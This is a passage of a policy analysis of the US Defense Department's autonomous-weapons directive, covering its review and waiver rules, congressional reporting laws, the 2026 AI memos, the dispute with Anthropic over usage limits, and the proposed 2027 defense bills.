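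The principles don't settle the most disputed phrase in the directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", because the "responsible" principle has almost the same wording. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* proposed that "human beings should exercise appropriate levels of judgment". DoD kept "appropriate" but changed "human beings" to "DoD personnel" and added "and care".

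In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government defended the word "appropriate" as flexible, arguing that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. It said the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

This makes sense for a ship under missile attack, whose crew may have only seconds to respond. But when a loitering munition searches a valley for hours, a person may have time to look at each target. The flexible standard allows reviewers to demand more human involvement for the munition, but does not require them to.

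Human Rights Watch objected that the directive does not make clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. The directive partly answers the second objection. For weapons that need senior approval, the three officials must verify that the design allows appropriate judgment. The services must make that decision for exempt weapons. The first objection is harder to answer, but DoD could keep a flexible standard and still publish examples of weapons or uses that would fail it.

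The standard may spread to planning software. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that a defense bill would bar DoD from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that the bill does not explain what that would involve.

### Whether the 2023 directive restrains these weapons

Some of the 2023 changes match what outside experts had requested. In *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* (2022), a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Kahn called on DoD to cite the ethical principles directly, especially in its guidelines for testing and operator training. Kahn also wanted the new AI offices to have a role in the reviews. DoD added the principles and gave CDAO a seat on the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, but the directive's testing section and training clauses do not name the principles.

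Kahn had asked for "positive human control" too. DoD instead deleted several references to "control". An official said at the January 2023 briefing that the deletions were "for technical accuracy", and that it was cleaner to focus on judgment. Human Rights Watch preferred "control" because it covers both the mental decision to use force and the physical ability to stop it.

More broadly, Human Rights Watch criticized the policy for not prohibiting anything. It called for bans on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows both if senior officials review and approve them, and those officials can request a waiver of the review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch noted that the directive repeats the principles' commitments on bias and deactivating faulty systems, but argued that such rules would be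 truly effective only alongside bans.

The official who spoke to Garamone called the update "a clarification, not a major change", and said DoD still considered the 2012 policy fundamentally sound. That description is fair, but it also supports the criticism, since the 2012 policy did not ban these weapons either. The US government's case against a ban is that autonomy could save lives. In a March 2018 white paper, it argued that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

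That argument depends on how well a particular weapon works, and the public has no test results to judge by. Even strong results would not satisfy people who think it is wrong for a machine to choose a person to kill. The principles don't address this objection, because they cover how DoD builds and uses AI, on the assumption that some of it will be in weapons.

Human Rights Watch was less persuasive about another change. The directive had defined an "unintended engagement" as force that damages unintended targets, and DoD changed this to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the new wording would exclude indirect harm, such as harm to civilians from damaged infrastructure. The official replied that DoD meant to broaden the definition, and the 2023 text still expressly includes unacceptable collateral damage.

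### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

In response to the White House's June 2026 order to update the directive, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argued in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that officials focus too much on the drone or munition that delivers the force. Software can combine sensor data, assign targets and determine when to strike, and they expect it will soon do all this without an operator. They proposed that the definition of an autonomous weapon system cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

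Bondar and Mande described how such software grew out of the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions and a single small drone can need a team of three to six people. Ukraine's Delta system connects its drones and sensors. In March 2026, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense made the Maven Smart System, which DoD uses for intelligence and targeting, a formal program. Bondar and Mande want the military to adopt this kind of software faster.

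It is less clear how much their definition would cover. They wrote that it would bring in any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This could include a program that only recommends targets, but the proposed definition requires a system to engage targets without further human intervention, which such a program does not do. If software chose a target and launched a munition without human intervention, the software and munition together would arguably be an autonomous weapon system under the 2023 text. Rewriting the definition would remove doubt about that case, but covering recommendation tools would take a separate rule.

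Noah Tan, in Just Security, argued that the definitions need only an update. Tan wanted DoD to specify how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group" and to explain how the definitions classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack. Tan's disagreement with CSIS is limited, because Tan also expected autonomy to move from individual weapons into networks of connected systems, which would make rules written for a single weapon harder to apply.

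Tan's more modest approach has the practical advantage that DoD could add examples of networked weapons without bringing every planning tool into a review that three top officials must approve. But examples alone would not require anyone to review a program that recommends targets so quickly that the person approving them has little time to think. Such a program would still have to follow the AI principles, but DoD has not published the requirements that would show whether it does.

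## Who can waive, change or drop these rules?

The 2023 directive, the AI Ethical Principles and the Responsible AI Pathway are department policy, not statute, so DoD's leaders can rewrite or withdraw them without a vote in Congress. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter issued the original directive in 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which canceled and replaced it. A Secretary of Defense adopted the five principles in 2020, and a later Secretary could drop them.

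The rules are binding inside DoD until someone waives, changes or drops them. A program manager can't skip the senior review by arguing that it is only policy, but people outside the department generally can't go to court to enforce it. If DoD canceled the review, its forces would still have to obey the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians, and any statute that Congress had passed.

### The waiver for urgent military need

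DoD can also waive the senior review for one weapon without changing the directive. Section 4.2 of the 2023 directive allows this in cases of "urgent military need". Any official who takes part in the review can request a waiver, and the Deputy Secretary decides whether to grant it (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). One person can therefore waive a review that normally requires three senior officials to agree.

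Suppose a commander urgently wanted a loitering munition that picks out armored vehicles by itself. With a waiver, the munition would still need testing and a legal review, and its AI would have to be consistent with the principles, but the three officials would not have to verify this before troops used it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized DoD for keeping the waiver when it reissued the directive. There is a reasonable case for a waiver, since an enemy may introduce a new kind of drone or missile faster than three senior offices can agree on a response. But people rushing a weapon into a war are more likely to miss its faults. There appears to be no public record of DoD granting a waiver.

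### What DoD must tell Congress

Congress has not taken over the decision, but it has required DoD to report on it. It did so through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law and one of the few bills that Congress treats as having to pass every year. Basumallik and colleagues describe three requirements, each from a different year's act:

- Changes (fiscal year 2024, section 251): DoD must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and explain what it changed and why.
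- Approvals (fiscal year 2025, section 1066): DoD must report every year, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed under the directive, including any that received a waiver.
- Waivers (fiscal year 2026, section 1061): DoD must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified, though DoD may add a classified annex.

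All three laws let DoD act first and report afterward. The reports go to committees, and even an unclassified notice may not be public. Basumallik and colleagues point out that DoD also does not have to tell the committees when a waiver lasts longer than it estimated. They recommend requiring a new notice for each extension and regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

None of these requirements mentions the principles or the Pathway, so DoD could change the directive indirectly. Senior reviewers have to check AI weapons against the Pathway, which also defines "robust AI". If DoD withdrew or rewrote the Pathway, the reviewers' task would change without any change to the directive's text. DoD could then argue that it had not changed the directive and so owed Congress no briefing.

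Section 1533 of the 2026 act may give the principles some support. It requires a team led by CDAO to develop, by June 2027, a standard way of assessing DoD's AI models that covers "compliance with ethical principles". DoD then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in DoD use it each year, and systems that are still only in research or testing are excluded. A model inside a munition that a few small units operate might never count as major.

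### Hegseth's AI strategy memo

The rules came under pressure on 9 January 2026, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that called for an "AI-first" military. Basumallik and colleagues quote him as writing that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

Hegseth also changed the meaning of "responsible AI" from following the five principles, as in the 2021 Hicks memo, to avoiding models with ideological "tuning" and models whose vendors restrict lawful military uses. He ordered that DoD's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language so that vendors could not add their own limits. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

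The memo appears not to repeal any of the five principles by name. "Equitable" is the most at risk, because Hegseth rejected diversity, equity and inclusion in AI and the word sounds like "equity." But the principle concerns unintended bias, and correcting a munition that mistakes tractors for armored vehicles has nothing to do with ideology. A program office could follow both the memo and the principle, but staff may stop looking for such errors because they associate "equitable" with a policy their leaders oppose.

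The waiver board could matter more for the directive, since no statute requires the senior review. On a broad reading, the board could excuse a weapon from that review. On a narrower one, a general memo about speeding up AI does not replace the directive's own waiver, which only the Deputy Secretary can grant. The narrower reading seems better, but Hegseth outranks the Deputy Secretary and could settle the question either way.

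If the board did waive the review, Congress might not hear about it promptly. Section 1061 applies to waivers "under" the directive, and DoD might argue that the board's waiver was not issued under it. According to the Arms Control Association, Hegseth's order implied that DoD would reassess its earlier restraints.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" policy soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. DoD had asked for "full, unrestricted access". Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policies for DoD but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defense but objected that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

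In February and March 2026, DoD designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and began a six-month phase-out of the company's products, though CBS News reported that DoD was still using them in the war with Iran. The Arms Control Association called DoD's moves against the company "unprecedented coercive actions."

Both sides could find some support in the 2023 directive. DoD has maintained that the law, its policies and its chain of command are enough. An official told NOTUS in June that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official was wrong to say that the directive always keeps a human in the loop, but the directive does require realistic testing, as well as senior approval for most autonomous weapons that attack people or vehicles. If Claude was as unreliable as Amodei said, a weapon that depended on it should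 have failed the review.

Anthropic's request for a contract limit makes sense because the directive permits fully autonomous weapons once senior officials approve them. Those officials might judge a model reliable when its maker did not. They could also waive the review, or DoD could rewrite the directive. A contract was the one safeguard that DoD could not change by itself, which is also why DoD objected to it. A military that depends on a company's software has good reason to worry that the company might refuse to support it during a war.

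OpenAI also made a deal with DoD, and CBS News reported that the company had described contract language honoring its own "red lines", which included autonomous lethal weapons. How much such a clause protects depends on its exact wording. If it forbids only what the law and DoD policy already forbid, it can protect less when the policy changes. If it forbids more than that, DoD has agreed to the kind of limit it refused to accept from Anthropic.

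By May 2026, DoD had announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### The order to update the directive

President Donald Trump extended DoD's position to all national security agencies on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered the agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US personnel depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but may make exceptions for up to a year.

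Section 3(a) gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the new text was due on 3 September. DoD must then review it every year to keep up with changes in AI. The update must respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's four policies, which Trump called adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

These policies have competing aims. Under "adoption", agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who disliked the senior review could call it one. But under "assurance", AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test it rigorously. Trump canceled National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, but told DoD to update Directive 3000.09, which suggests that the White House expected some version of the directive to remain in force.

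The memorandum does not name the five AI principles, but it overlaps with some of them. Both include reliability. The memorandum's "controllable" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to "governable", and its section on accountability keeps commanders responsible for how they use AI. "Traceable" and "equitable" have no clear counterparts, since the memorandum prohibits "ideological bias" but not technical bias. DoD could therefore remove the directive's references to the principles, or keep them all, and still comply with the President's order.

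The deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) argued that weakening the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that DoD had fielded too quickly.

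Gallego asked Hegseth six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. They covered:

1. how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from software that recommends targets
2. whether DoD had studied the risk that adversaries would use accidents to undermine US access to allied territory
3. how DoD was balancing speed against the threat of enemy manipulation
4. what protects civilians in countries that host US forces
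5. whether DoD briefs allies about autonomous weapons in their territory
6. which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a DoD office for such weapons, has any.

Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week, and none appears to have been made public since. Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he also thought Congress should pass a law protecting the human role in decisions about force. His trust is plausible because troops don't want weapons that might hit their own side, but it is less reassuring about civilians, who have no say in which weapons the military buys.

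### Whether the 2023 text still stands

No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so whether DoD has kept the senior review or the references to the principles cannot be determined. DoD may have missed the deadline or issued a text that it has not released. The White House memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new rules for military AI may be secret.

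The 2023 directive is the latest public version and is probably still in force. Members of the defense committees should know more, because the 2024 reporting law required DoD to brief them by about 3 October if it met the September deadline.

There is also no sign that DoD has formally repealed the principles or the Pathway. Both could still change, because Trump ordered agencies to revise all related policies once the new guidance was issued and to review them annually. The Pathway looks more vulnerable, because DoD has since reorganized several offices that were supposed to carry it out.

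Meanwhile, DoD is expanding its use of these weapons. It plans to combine its scattered drone programs under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. DoD wants the command to have some of the powers of a military service. If those powers included buying weapons, the command might have to submit its own weapons for senior review, and the directive would need to make that duty clear.

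### The 2027 defense bills

Congress could make the rules harder to drop by putting them into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in its version of the 2027 NDAA, which it finished on 10 June. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would make the existing review process law and require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

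The Senate committee would also define that standard in more detail than DoD has. A weapon would have to let a human operator supervise it, intervene or stop it. It would also need a fail-safe way to return to manual control and have to record the data and logic it used to choose targets. DoD would have to track failures and near misses in a central repository. A separate provision would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

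The supervision requirement could be a bigger change than putting the review into law. Under the 2023 directive, senior officials can approve an autonomous weapon that no operator can stop. A loitering munition that searches for vehicles after losing its radio link might not meet the Senate committee's standard, even if it performed well in tests. Yet the Arms Control Association concluded that the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, and the committee's text does urge DoD to "maximize uses" of the technology. The strictness of the rule would depend on what counts as supervision.

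The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead require DoD to update its own policy within a year of the bill becoming law, with procedures for identifying the people who authorize, supervise and end each use of force. That would leave DoD much more freedom over the content than the Senate version. But the House version would reach further by covering AI that helps to plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The 2023 directive generally does not apply to such software.

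Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". DoD used AI heavily to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Clark explained that specialists in different fields check one another's work in traditional planning, but that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, supported congressional oversight but warned that the restrictions might be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improved.

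Bender's concern applies even more to the Senate version, because only Congress can amend a statute. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date within six months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider them. They also note that the Senate version does not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still excuse a weapon from a review that had become law. A sensible compromise would put the review and the conditions for waiving it into statute and leave the technical standards to DoD. Neither version appears to give the five AI principles the force of law.

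Both were still committee versions in July 2026, and the final bill could differ from either. According to the Senate committee's summary, its bill would also allow the creation of a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to the memo that Vincent obtained, the officials setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command were still making plans on 30 November in case Congress did not pass the legislation they wanted, which suggests that the defense bill had not yet become law.
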